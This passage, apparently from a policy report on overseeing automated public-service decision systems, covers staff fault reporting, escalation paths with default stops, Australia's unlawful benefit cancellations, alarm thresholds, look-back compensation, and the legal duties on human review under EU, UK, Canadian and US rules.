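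*Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) found that employees follow unspoken rules, such as never going over the boss's head, not raising a problem without solid data, and treating criticism of a procedure as criticism of whoever introduced it. People can hold these beliefs even under a manager who has never punished anybody for speaking up. The rule about data is especially harmful to the reporting of system faults, because an assessor can rarely prove a fault from her own cases.

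Edmondson's research also popularized the term "psychological safety", a team's shared belief that its members can ask questions, admit mistakes or disagree without suffering for it. Staff are sometimes right to doubt that they can. The Thirlwall Inquiry examined an English hospital where senior doctors had warned managers about a nurse later convicted of murdering babies. Some of the clinicians who raised concerns came under investigation, according to Bond Turner's *Thirlwall Inquiry Report Published* (2026), a summary by a law firm that represented families. If an agency treats someone who reports a fault this way, colleagues will probably remember it for years.

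Staff who have nothing to fear may still stay silent if they think reporting a fault won't change anything. Suppose an assessor would give an hour of her own time to get a bad rule fixed. If she thinks a report has a 5% chance of getting it fixed, reporting is worth three minutes to her, and she won't fill in a ten-minute form. If she has seen one report in four lead to a fix, it is worth 15 minutes, and she will. Telling staff what came of their reports may therefore encourage reporting as much as shortening the form, provided that some reports do lead to a fix.

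Competent staff also tend to solve the problem in front of them and move on. Tucker and Edmondson watched hospital nurses at work for *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (2003). When something went wrong, the nurses usually did what was needed to continue caring for the patient and seldom told anyone who could remove the cause. A nurse who fetches missing supplies from the next ward has solved her problem in a few minutes, but nobody finds out why the supplies were missing, and the next ward may now run short.

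An override is often this kind of workaround, because afterwards the assessor has no further reason to think about the rule. An agency can add one question to the override form: "Could this happen to other people?" If she ticks yes, the software can open a report with the case details and her reason for the override already filled in.

### How much hospital reporting systems capture

Hospitals have long had formal systems for staff to report incidents. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services found that 13.5% of Medicare patients suffered an adverse event in hospital, then checked whether hospitals had incident reports for those events. Staff had filed none for the vast majority, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) gives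 the share missed as 86%.

The office repeated the exercise with 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. It found 299 harm events among them and, in 2023, got survey answers from 154 hospitals about 266 of those events. Hospitals had missed 49%, and for another 16% the answer was unclear, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). They had definitely captured 94 events, about 35%. The capture rate was therefore between 35% and 51%, compared with 14% in 2012.

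Some of that improvement may come from a wider definition. The earlier study looked for incident reports, while the later one also counted events that a hospital had detected through other surveillance. A hospital whose software scans patient records for signs of harm could score better in the later study even if its staff reported no more than before.

Staff did not regard 46% of the missed events as harm, according to Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. In other cases, they said that recording such events was not standard practice. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes much of this to narrow definitions of harm and recommends that federal agencies agree on a common set. Hospitals investigated few of the events they captured, and even fewer led to improvements.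 Of the 94 captured events, hospitals were legally required to report 15 to outside bodies and reported five, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*.

A benefits agency may be able to tolerate a low reporting rate better than a hospital can, because one software fault produces many similar errors. Even at the 14% reporting rate of 2012, the bug that hit 30 branches would produce about four reports. But this holds only if staff decide independently whether to report. If every assessor believes that she caused the blank field herself, the fault will produce no reports, whether it affects thirty cases or three thousand. The 46% figure suggests that staff often share such beliefs. An agency should therefore label its button "This result looks wrong" rather than "Report a system fault", so that staff don't have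 to diagnose the cause before they press it.

### What aviation does differently

American aviation workers can report safety problems to an organization other than their employer. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics send NASA reports of hazards and of their own mistakes. NASA's analysts may phone the reporter for more detail, and they then remove anything that would identify the reporter.

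NASA cannot fine a pilot or take away a licence. The FAA can, but it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA also warns the people who can deal with reported hazards and publishes a monthly bulletin of lessons from the reports, so pilots can see that somebody reads them.

An agency can copy the independent recipient, the confidentiality and the bulletin fairly directly. The immunity matters less to most of its staff, since an assessor who reports a software fault usually hasn't broken any rules. But it matters a great deal to assessors who have invented a condition to get an applicant enough hours. They know exactly where the rule fails, and they cannot say so without confessing. To hear from them, an agency could promise not to discipline anyone who reports such entries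 promptly and gained nothing from them.

Removing all identifying details from reports would be a mistake in a benefits system. NASA can learn from a near miss without knowing which flight it was, because the flight is over. A benefits agency still has to find the claimant and correct her award, so it must keep the case number even if it hides the reporter's name. Pilots also have a personal reason to report faults, because the next failure could kill them. A wrong care award does not harm the assessor, so her agency has to make reporting quicker than it is in aviation.

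ASRS also can't show how common a hazard is. No voluntary channel can, because nobody knows how many people saw the hazard and didn't report it. Ten reports about a rule are a good reason to examine it, but a lack of reports isn't evidence that the rule works.

### Specifying the channel

The report button should be on the screen that shows the result, next to the buttons for accepting and overriding it. Horizon's designers left such a button out, and a helpline did not make up for it. Pressing the button should not delay the applicant's case or commit the assessor to an override, because she may want to report a pattern behind a result she has already corrected.

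When a staff member reports a fault, the software should attach a copy of the case as it stood: the entries, the result, the software version and the rules that produced the result. She then doesn't have to know which rule is at fault, and the recipient can group reports by rule. The copy has to be permanent. Sub-postmasters lost access to their logs after 42 or 60 days, so anybody who took longer than that to suspect Horizon had little evidence left.

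A named person outside the team that owns the system should receive fault reports. The owners will probably have to diagnose the fault, but they shouldn't decide alone whether there is one, since they may have promised that the software works or may have to pay for the repair. The recipient also needs free access to the supplier's logs and list of known bugs. The agency should write this access into the contract, or it may have to depend on the supplier to find out whether the supplier's own software is wrong, as the Post Office did with Fujitsu.

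Handling staff reports is manageable for a fairly large agency. If 400 assessors each send one report a month and a first reading takes ten minutes, the first readings take about 67 hours a month, less than half of one person's time. Smaller authorities that use the same software could share a recipient, who would also see faults that no single authority has enough cases to notice.

The software can acknowledge the report immediately, giving the recipient's name and the date by which she will reply. Her reply must say what she found and what the agency will do, even if the result was right. "We have passed your comments to the relevant team" is not an adequate reply. The agency should also show known faults on the case screen, so that an assessor who opens a case with a blank night-time answer learns that others have had trouble with it. The escalation path determines what the recipient does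 between the acknowledgement and the reply, including whether she can suspend a rule.

By default, only the recipient should see who sent a report. For staff who don't trust even the recipient, the agency needs an anonymous route. This should be a separate web page that works on a personal phone and lets staff describe the problem without giving a case number. Removing the name from the ordinary form is not enough, because the system's logs will usually show who had the case open when the report was sent, and in an office of three people the case number may be enough to identify the reporter. The page can give reporters a random code to enter later to read questions and the outcome. Anonymous reports will be harder to check, and the recipient will have to find matching cases without the reporter's help.

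Contractors need the same access to the channel as employees. Sub-postmasters were contractors, and so are many agency nurses and outsourced assessors. Whistleblower law may not protect all of them equally, and their firms can have reasons to keep quiet, such as an upcoming contract renewal. Their reports should go straight to the agency's recipient, not through their employer. The agency's contracts should also state that using the channel does not breach confidentiality or count against the firm.

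Nobody has tested this full design in a trial. The button, the permanent copy and the free access to logs are meant to prevent specific failures seen in Horizon, and the duty to reply is based on Taylor's experience. The other features are based on research on silence, the example of aviation, and judgement.

### A completed report

In this invented report, an assessor has found the blank-field fault from the earlier home-care example. The software fills in the first five rows, and she types the next five in about two minutes.

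| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Report number and time | 0417, Tuesday 3 March, 15:42 |
| Case | HC-20831, man aged 84 |
| Result | 7 hours a week |
| Rule and version | Night-time needs, rule N4, software version 3.2 |
| Entries used by the rule | Help at night: blank. Points given: 0 |
| What looks wrong? | He needs turning twice a night, but the result includes nothing for nights. |
| Why do you think so? | I ran out of time on the visit and left the night question blank. I filled it in today and ran the case again, and it went up to 11 hours. I think a blank counts as "no". |
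| What have you done about this case? | Corrected the entry. No override needed. |
| Could it affect other people? | Probably. Two colleagues here also skip that question when a visit runs late. I don't know about other offices. |
| Who may see your name? | The recipient only |
| Acknowledgement | Received by Helen Marsh, internal audit. Reply due by 17 March. |

The assessor gives Marsh something to check, though she hasn't proved a system fault and may be wrong about the cause. Marsh can ask for every case with a blank in that field, see how many points each one got, and phone a few of the applicants to find out whether they need help at night.

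A useful reply to the assessor might read: "You were right. Version 3.2 counts a blank as 'no help needed'. From Monday the software will not produce a result until somebody answers the question. We have found 212 open cases with a blank and are contacting those applicants now. We have not yet checked closed cases, and I will write again by 14 April to tell you what we decide about them."

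## Moving a report to someone who can stop the system

Helen Marsh could tell the assessor that the software would change on Monday because someone with power over it had agreed. In many agencies, the person in Marsh's role has no such backing. That person passes the report to the team that owns the system and asks again a month later, while the software keeps giving people too few hours.

An escalation path avoids this by giving each step an owner, a deadline and a default outcome that takes effect if the owner misses the deadline. The default deserves the most thought because without one, an official too busy to decide in effect keeps the rule running, and nobody has to take responsibility for that.

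### Steps, owners and defaults

The table shows one possible path for reports in a care or benefits agency, with separate routes for disputed cases and suspected faults. The deadlines are matters of judgement, and a hospital would need to set some of them in hours.

| Step | Owner | Deadline | Default if the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the disputed case | Senior reviewer who can change the result | 2 working days | The assessor's proposed result applies for now |
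| Triage the suspected fault | Recipient of the reports | 1 working day | The report goes to testing |
| Test similar cases | Analyst outside the team that owns the system | 5 working days | The agency holds harmful results under the rule |
| Continue, suspend the rule or stop the system | Senior official with stop authority | 1 working day | The rule stops |
| Correct the fault | System owner | 30 days | The rule stays off |
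| Look back at past decisions | Senior official outside that team | 30 days to list the people affected | Everyone with a harmful result under the rule counts as affected |
| Reply to the reporter | Recipient of the reports | 10 working days after the report | The report goes to the head of the agency |

Marsh receives the invented report about blank night-time answers on Tuesday 3 March and sorts it on Wednesday. If the assessor had mistyped something, Marsh would send it back as a case error, and if somebody had reported the same fault last week, she would join the two reports. This one describes a plausible new fault, so she sends it to testing, which she can do without believing it.

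The analyst copies every recent case with a blank in that field, fills in "no" and runs the copies again. If no result changes, the software is treating a blank as a "no". Phone calls to a small random sample of the applicants can then confirm a fault, but finding no errors doesn't prove the rule is right. If the rule is wrong in 10% of cases, a random sample of 30 will include at least one error 96% of the time, but if it is wrong in 2%, the sample will include no errors more than half the time.

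The official with stop authority gets the results on Wednesday 11 March and decides by Thursday. She has to sign the decision and give a reason whether she stops the rule or lets it continue. Marsh replies on Friday, and the change takes effect on Monday.

Before releasing a correction, the system owner should run it on past cases, including those the old rule got right. In 2023 an Australian department repaired two errors in its software for penalising unemployed people. The repairs caused a third error, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The department's IT staff had found the first error in April 2020, more than three years before the repair.

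### Unlawful cancellations in Australia

That software runs the Targeted Compliance Framework, which Australia introduced in July 2018. Unemployed people on benefits must complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Those who miss tasks without a valid reason collect demerits, and after five they may enter the "penalty zone". There, the first failure costs one week's payment, the second costs two weeks' payment, and the third cancels the payment, so the person must wait four weeks and apply again. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and Services Australia decides on the penalties.

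Until April 2022, an officer who found no reasonable excuse for the third failure had to cancel the payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so the officer also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response for that person. For example, someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up in the afternoon might not deserve to lose the payment. But the software still cancelled the payment as soon as an officer recorded the failure, and officers did not consider whether cancellation was right for the person.

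Services Australia had come close to spotting the problem a year earlier, in April 2021, when it asked DEWR (then part of a larger department) what removing "must" would mean and said a meeting was "critically important". DEWR answered that the bill would support existing processes without changing them, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again. Nobody had the job of comparing the new wording with the software. Within DEWR, the policy team assumed the lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers assumed the policy team understood the amendment.

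Routine checks also missed the fault. DEWR tested the software against its business rules, which had the same defect. Services Australia checked whether decisions had a legal basis, but its staff assumed that the automated step was lawful.

In September 2023, outside lawyers noticed the problem while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally request advice on it. The lawyers sent a draft in March 2024, and the Secretary, who heads the department, paused the cancellations on 4 July. The lawyers finished their advice in September. Iain Anderson, the Ombudsman, was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped the cancellations at the first warning, but he concluded that the draft gave it enough reason to act.

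By then, the agencies had made 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with 16% of people using the employment service. If the cancellations were spread evenly over the 27 months, at 8.4 a week, roughly 350 came after the lawyers' first warning and more than 100 after the draft advice. Under the path in the table, the rule would have stopped by mid-October 2023 unless a named official had signed a decision to continue.

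The pause did not stop every cancellation at first. After the decision to pause, the software cancelled the payments of 45 more people under a separate provision, which covers those who fail to get back in touch with their employment service. DEWR paused that provision on 24 September 2024. In February 2025, Services Australia was still sending letters warning people that they could lose their payment at the next failure. DEWR did not revise its guidelines for the contractors who run the employment service until June.

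DEWR made no announcement in July 2024. Its officials told Anderson's office about the problem on 27 November. They briefed the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), a welfare advocacy body, the same day, according to ACOSS's *Immediate Action in response to potential illegality of Targeted Compliance Framework* (2024). A note in a data release the next day said cancellations had appeared incorrect in July 2024 and that the department had stopped them immediately. Information Age (2025) also dates the discovery to that July, ten months after the lawyers' warning. The Secretary told a Senate committee about the pause in February 2025, and DEWR began contacting the people affected on 5 June.

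DEWR paused further penalties in March 2025 because of other legal and operational failures that affected over 10,000 people, according to ACOSS (2025). In June, the consultancy Deloitte finished a review of the software and could not give assurance that its decisions were sound.

### The seven recommendations

DEWR accepted all seven recommendations in Anderson's first report, and Services Australia accepted the five that applied to it. The table compares the recommendations with the progress that Simon Duggan, DEWR's current Secretary, described in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (2026) and that DEWR described in late October 2026.

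| Recommendation | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Keep the cancellations paused until the process is lawful | Still paused; DEWR expects to resume them in early 2027 |
| Issue the Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards that Parliament required in 2022 | In draft, after a public consultation in September |
| Give staff a short guide to who does what when a law changes | The two agencies have a joint protocol |
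| Train decision-makers every year in administrative law | DEWR has mandatory annual training |
| Keep checking that the system complies with the law | DEWR is testing and mapping the processes that affect payments |
| Plan how to find and remedy large errors | A wider compensation process has begun |
| Correct automated errors quickly and tell the Ombudsman promptly | No separate measure in Duggan's August update |

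Two other parts of the framework restarted on 26 October 2026. DEWR can again cancel payments when people fail to reconnect with their employment service within four weeks, and suspend payments when people refuse work. Duggan had made the restart conditional on successful testing. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026) reports that welfare groups advising DEWR on the framework objected that DEWR had not shown how the new process would prevent unlawful decisions.

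The objection has some merit, because the department restarted penalties while the safeguards that Parliament had required four years earlier were still in draft. But it has kept the most heavily criticised cancellations paused until people can make the decisions. The government has set aside A$44 million, largely for human decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026).

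### When a count of reports should raise an alarm

Most suspected faults reach an agency as scattered reports from staff who each saw one odd result. Suppose staff normally send two reports a week about a rule, mostly because of unusual cases or misunderstandings. Marsh needs to know how many reports in a week should lead to a test, even if none looks convincing alone.

If reports arrive independently of one another and at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of m reports a week, the chance of exactly k is:

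P(k) = e^(−m) · m^k / k!

When the weekly average m is 2, seven or more reports arrive in 0.45% of weeks, so an alarm set at seven would go off falsely about once every four years. If a fault raises the average to eight, each week has a 69% chance of bringing seven or more, and Marsh gets the alarm after about 1.5 weeks on average.

She watches many rules, though. The 400 assessors in the earlier example send about 92 reports a week, enough for 46 rules at two reports each. Across all 46, she would get a false alarm about every five weeks. That rate is tolerable if an alarm only starts a test, but not if it stops a rule automatically.

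If staff expect nothing to come of a report and send only one in ten, the averages fall to 0.2 reports in a normal week and 0.8 in a week with the fault. An alarm set at three reports a week then catches the fault in only 4.7% of weeks, so it takes about 21 weeks to go off. If the fault harms 50 people a week, the low reporting rate raises the number harmed before the alarm from about 75 to more than 1,000.

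| Average reports a week: normal, with fault | Alarm | Average wait for the alarm | False alarms for one rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 8 | 7 in a week | 1.5 weeks | One in 4 years |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 3 in a week | 21 weeks | One in 17 years |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 2 in a week | 5 weeks | About one a year |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 4 in a four-week block | 10 weeks | One in 8 years |

Setting the alarm threshold at two is quicker but would give Marsh nearly one false alarm a week across 46 rules. Counting in four-week blocks halves the wait without causing that many false alarms.

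The Poisson assumption is often wrong in an office. An assessor who shows the blank field to her colleagues at a meeting may prompt five reports that afternoon, all about one case. Such clusters cause more false alarms than the formula predicts. Marsh can reduce the problem by counting how many offices report a rule instead of how many reports come in. She should also check the threshold against past counts and adjust for busy weeks.

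No threshold would have caught the Australian fault. Unlawful cancellations averaged 8.4 a week nationwide, so even if staff had reported one in ten, Marsh's counterpart would have received less than one report a week. The officers had no reason to report anything, because each cancellation looked normal to them. The only useful warning came from lawyers who compared the process with the law.

One well-evidenced report of a legal or coding defect should therefore go straight to testing, whatever the count. A count helps when each report is weak evidence, because many weak reports are unlikely to be a coincidence. A person who can point to the word "may" in the law and a screen that offers no choice already has strong evidence, and six more reports of the same defect would add little. The defect also affects every case the rule covers, so waiting for more reports lets it harm more people.

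### Toyota's stop cord

Toyota's car factories let the workers who see faults stop the line. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord beside the line or, in some plants, presses a button. This calls a team leader, who tries to fix the problem while the car keeps moving. If the leader hasn't fixed it by the time the car reaches a set point, that section of the line stops.

An agency can copy two features of this design. A worker can pull the cord on suspicion alone, and the line then stops unless someone resolves the concern in time. DEWR's default was the opposite, and cancellations continued until the Secretary was ready to stop them.

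The cord works better on a car assembly line than in a system that makes decisions about people. Stopping the line doesn't harm a half-built car, but stopping a benefit payment may leave someone unable to pay the rent. A factory worker can often see a defect, such as a loose bolt, and the leader can inspect it on the spot, whereas an assessor sees a figure that may be right, and checking the rule behind it can take days.

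A software rule also runs in every office at once. If each of 400 assessors could halt it nationally and did so wrongly once a year, there would be more than one false stop per working day. A smaller version of the cord would let an assessor hold a harmful result in one of her own cases for two working days while the senior reviewer looks at it. If assessors in several offices held results under the same rule, the agency could hold all harmful results under that rule until Marsh had sorted the reports. Nobody appears to have tested such a scheme in a benefits agency, so these limits are judgements.

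### Weighing a stop against carrying on

Let p be the chance that a suspected fault is real, C the harm per week if it is real and the rule keeps running, and S the harm per week of suspending the rule. Suspending is better when:

p·C > S, or p > S/C

For the Australian cancellations, S was small. The people DEWR later compensated received about A$1,450 each on average, so at 8.4 cancellations a week, a pause would have cost at most about A$12,000 a week in payments the agencies might lawfully have stopped. If the department considered it five times as bad to wrongly withhold a dollar from someone in poverty as to wrongly pay one, it should have paused once it thought the fault was 20% likely. Warnings from its own legal advisers were surely enough to reach that threshold.

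This calculation leaves out the effect of a pause on other people. Penalties exist partly to make benefit recipients keep appointments, and a long pause weakens that incentive. That is a reason to investigate quickly, but it hardly justifies months of cancellations that may be unlawful.

S is much larger when stopping the software delays help. Suppose the home-care system makes 500 decisions a week and 20 of them have a blank night-time answer. Stopping the whole system would make all 500 applicants wait, most of them for results that were right, while holding only the 20 would make just those applicants wait for a phone call. Better still, the authority could immediately start the seven hours already granted and add the night-time help after the call.

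An agency can stop part of a system by suspending one rule, holding only refusals and cuts, returning to the previous version of the software, or letting the software recommend while a person decides. These partial stops usually do less harm than a full one. Holding only refusals and cuts is especially useful when a fault affects existing recipients, because they keep what they already receive while the agency checks. A full stop makes sense when nobody can tell which results are wrong, or when wrong approvals and wrong refusals could both cause serious harm.

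A partial stop can also miss much of the harm. DEWR paused cancellations, but automated systems and contractors could still suspend payments during the pause, as the Antipoverty Centre complains. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that contractors issued 1,373,295 suspensions to 734,220 people in 2023–24. A suspension usually does less damage than a cancellation because people who meet the requirement get back pay, but someone who needs the money for food this week may not be able to wait.

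The agency needs to build and test its off switches before it has to use them. In late 2025, DEWR was still pausing cancellations manually and was strengthening its checks that the pauses were holding, according to its *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program*. Whoever orders a stop should ask the next morning for a count of the affected decisions, which should be zero.

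### Indiana's five-week pause

Indiana acted faster than Australia, but also quietly. Its Medicaid waivers pay for disabled people to live at home instead of in an institution. In January 2026, case managers began using an assessment system called interRAI, first developed for nursing homes, to help decide who qualified. The state had previously approved nearly everyone, but internal estimates suggested that about 90% should pass. Denials then rose sharply, and advocates and Democratic lawmakers feared that many were wrong, according to the Indiana Capital Chronicle's *Indiana reviews Medicaid waiver assessments amid scrutiny of new tool*.

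On 31 August the state's Family and Social Services Administration paused decisions on assessments awaiting review by its disability bureau, saying it wanted to check that case managers were assessing people consistently. The Arc of Indiana, a disability-rights group, learned of the pause only after filing a records request on 30 September. Decisions resumed on 5 October.

The state ordered new assessments for people with pending denials. It also began withdrawing the denials of people who were appealing or had raised concerns, so that it could reassess them. Mentors and specially trained assessors carry out the new assessments alongside the usual case manager. People who pass keep their waiver, and those who fail can appeal. This remedy is fairly generous to anyone who complained, but it may do nothing for people who accepted a wrong denial. A look-back review would have to identify them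 from the records.

The state blames variation between case managers and says it remains fully confident in interRAI. The Arc's chief executive, Kim Dodson, agrees that the tool is not the fundamental problem. But her group wants to know how the state uses the answers to decide eligibility, including which answers count and where the thresholds are. Even if the tool is sound and the answers are accurate, the state's threshold could still exclude people who qualify.

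The new assessments could help settle this. If trained assessors give different answers about the same people and most of the denials disappear, the problem was probably how case managers used the tool. If the answers stay much the same and experienced clinicians still think that many of the people denied need an institution's level of care, the problem is probably the threshold. Outsiders could judge this only if the state published both sets of results. A surge in denials can't settle the question, because the state expected more denials when it adopted the tool.

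The state resumed decisions after five weeks, which limited the delay for new applicants. If the threshold was the problem, though, better-trained assessors will now apply a faulty threshold more consistently.

### Finding people already harmed

A look-back review starts with the first date the fault could have affected somebody, and it should include people who never complained. For the Australian cancellations, that date was 8 April 2022, when the law changed. Anderson had already criticised Australian agencies over another case, in which they had unlawfully divided people's earnings between benefit periods. He found that they should have made more progress in identifying and helping the people affected, according to Austaxpolicy's *Ombudsman releases second investigation report*.

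DEWR found all 964 people but offered compensation only to those it believed would have kept their payment if an officer had used the discretion properly. It reasoned that the government's compensation scheme covers actual loss, and that some people would have lost the payment anyway. Anderson replied that the agencies had still cut these people off unlawfully, whatever a lawful decision might have been.

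The department's records supported compensation for 603 people. The department invited the other 361 to send more information. Only 54 did, and it approved 37 of them. It approved another 11 after rechecking its own records. By 1 December 2025, it had recommended A$936,125 in compensation for 651 people, and 604 had been paid.

About 15% of those who had to supply information did so, and more than two-thirds of that group succeeded. The people who replied probably had stronger cases than the rest, so the other 307 might have succeeded less often. But failing to reply is poor evidence that a person lost nothing, because 24% of all those affected had a recorded difficulty such as homelessness, mental illness or trouble with reading. The events were also up to three years old, and DEWR's first letter did not give the date of the cancellation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman judged the process unfair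 because it made people do so much to correct the agencies' mistake.

Repaying everybody would have cost only about A$450,000 more, if the 313 people without an award had lost about as much as the others. Some of that money would have gone to people whom a careful officer would also have cut off. But the department would have avoided hundreds of individual reviews, and people with further losses could still have claimed for them.

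The wider look-back that began in October 2026 will be harder. It covers cancellations up to the end of 2025, starting from April 2022 for people who refused or left work and from December 2020 for people who failed to reconnect. In the reconnection cases, the software started the four-week period too early, leaving people two fewer days to respond. Economic Justice Australia, a network of legal centres, estimates that about 310,000 people had payments cancelled illegally. DEWR cites earlier data in which a large majority of people who did not reconnect reported having a job three months later. Both may be right, because someone who had already found work and left the benefit would lose no money from an unlawful cancellation.

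For this larger group, the department invites the people most likely to qualify to make a claim, and anyone else affected may also apply. A written statement is usually enough to claim the lost benefit, and claims for other losses of up to A$250 need minimal evidence, according to DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework*. DEWR aims to decide within 90 days and offers a review. Claiming is easier than in the first round, but nobody is paid without applying. If the response rate is close to the earlier 15%, most of those invited will get nothing, including some who went without food or couldn't pay rent.

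An agency could combine the two approaches. If its records show that a person stayed eligible and lost a known amount, it should pay that amount without requiring a claim. If the records show that the person had started a job, it could reasonably invite them to claim. Each letter should give the date of the wrong decision, the reason it was wrong and the amount owed, so the person can tell whether to ask for more.

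Marsh has promised the assessor a decision about closed cases by 14 April. If the authority kept the entries behind each result, it can list everyone version 3.2 assessed with a blank night-time answer and phone those still at home. If it kept only the final number of hours, it will have to contact everyone that version assessed.

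## Meeting the legal duties on overrides and staff reports

Some of the safeguards described so far are legally required, and the rest are optional. As of December 2026, the law covers overrides more extensively than staff reports. Most of the rules depend on whether a person with real power reviewed the individual result, but they differ on how much power and time that person needs.

### Data protection in the EU and the UK

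Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to have a human intervene and to contest the decision. Decisions with real human involvement fall outside Article 22, which gives organisations a reason to grant staff an override power, although the article does not grant one itself.

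European regulators have issued joint guidelines on what counts as real human involvement. Under their test, quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* from Spain's data-protection regulator, the AEPD, the reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record how far people are involved, and at what stage, when it assesses the system's risks. The test sets no minimum time for a review. The Dutch regulator's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) acknowledged that nobody had yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful.

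The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) and better known as SCHUFA, after a German credit agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

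The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. So an organisation can't escape Article 22 just because somebody else formally makes the final decision. But the court did not say how often a bank must depart from the score before the bank no longer counts as drawing strongly on it.

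The ruling does not directly cover an agency that runs the software and makes the decision itself, but the same kind of evidence could count against it. If staff change only 0.6% of results, as Polish job-centre clerks reportedly did, the agency will find it hard to show that they had a real say. It would need other evidence, such as records of what staff checked, to show that they usually agreed with the software because it was right.

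The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law, and its rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". The Act allows most such decisions, as long as the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, reach a human and contest the result. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so a home-care agency gains less freedom from the change than a shop or a phone company.

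The Act does not define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations on what qualifies. In a post written before the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office followed the European approach, under which the reviewer must have the authority and capability to change the decision and must assess all the relevant data thoroughly. Privacy International's complaint about the Home Office's immigration tool also depends on what counts as meaningful involvement.

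### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides the duties between the company that makes a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the maker must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies and stay alert to automation bias. The design must also let them disregard or reverse a result and halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

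Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. A ministry that bought software with a working override button and then forbade everyone to press it would probably breach Article 26, even though the maker had complied with Article 14. But the article's next paragraph, which activeMind.legal's *Article 26* reproduces, leaves the organisation free to arrange its own staff and resources, so it could give the authority to a manager but not to the clerks.

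These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as public benefits, credit and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A European version of Robodebt would probably have fallen outside it, because averaging a year's income takes no AI. The GDPR does cover such software, because it applies to automated processing of any kind.

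### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments and covers both fixed rules and learned models. A department scores the likely impact of its system on a scale from I to IV. The software may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV. The directive also requires departments to train staff and monitor results, but it does not set how long a human must spend on a case.

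In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires US federal agencies to provide suitable human oversight for "high-impact" AI. This means AI that is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using any system that doesn't meet the requirements unless they grant a waiver. Each agency decides what oversight is suitable. The memorandum doesn't cover software that follows only human-written rules.

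California's privacy regulator has a more exact test, but it applies to larger businesses, not public agencies. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision on that basis. Otherwise, a business that uses the software for significant decisions, such as those about loans, jobs or health care, must notify people in advance and explain the result if they ask. It must also let them opt out or, in many cases, appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Businesses that already use such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

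### When the law gives the decision to an official

Older rules of administrative law can be stricter than any of these. *Avoiding (and investigating) automated maladministration* (Miller, 2023), by the ombudsman for the Australian state of New South Wales, describes how the state's revenue office used software to take unpaid fines directly from people's bank accounts. The law left officials some discretion over whether to issue each order, but the software issued the orders automatically. After the ombudsman raised concerns, the office had an official press "go" at the end of each day.

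A senior barrister advised that the process was unlawful before and after the change, because the official was adopting the machine's output without actively deciding whether to issue each order. This was a legal opinion, not a court ruling, but the principle behind it is well established. Miller adds that a lawful process can become unlawful if officials grow complacent and stop exercising their judgement. The principle doesn't help where the law fixes the result, as the Australian home-care rules do.

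### One office under eight sets of rules

In a hypothetical office, ten clerks handle applications for a care allowance. A machine-learning model recommends an amount for each application, and clerks may change it only with a manager's approval. Reading a file properly takes 11 minutes, but each clerk has only two minutes per case and gets through 1,080 cases in 36 hours.

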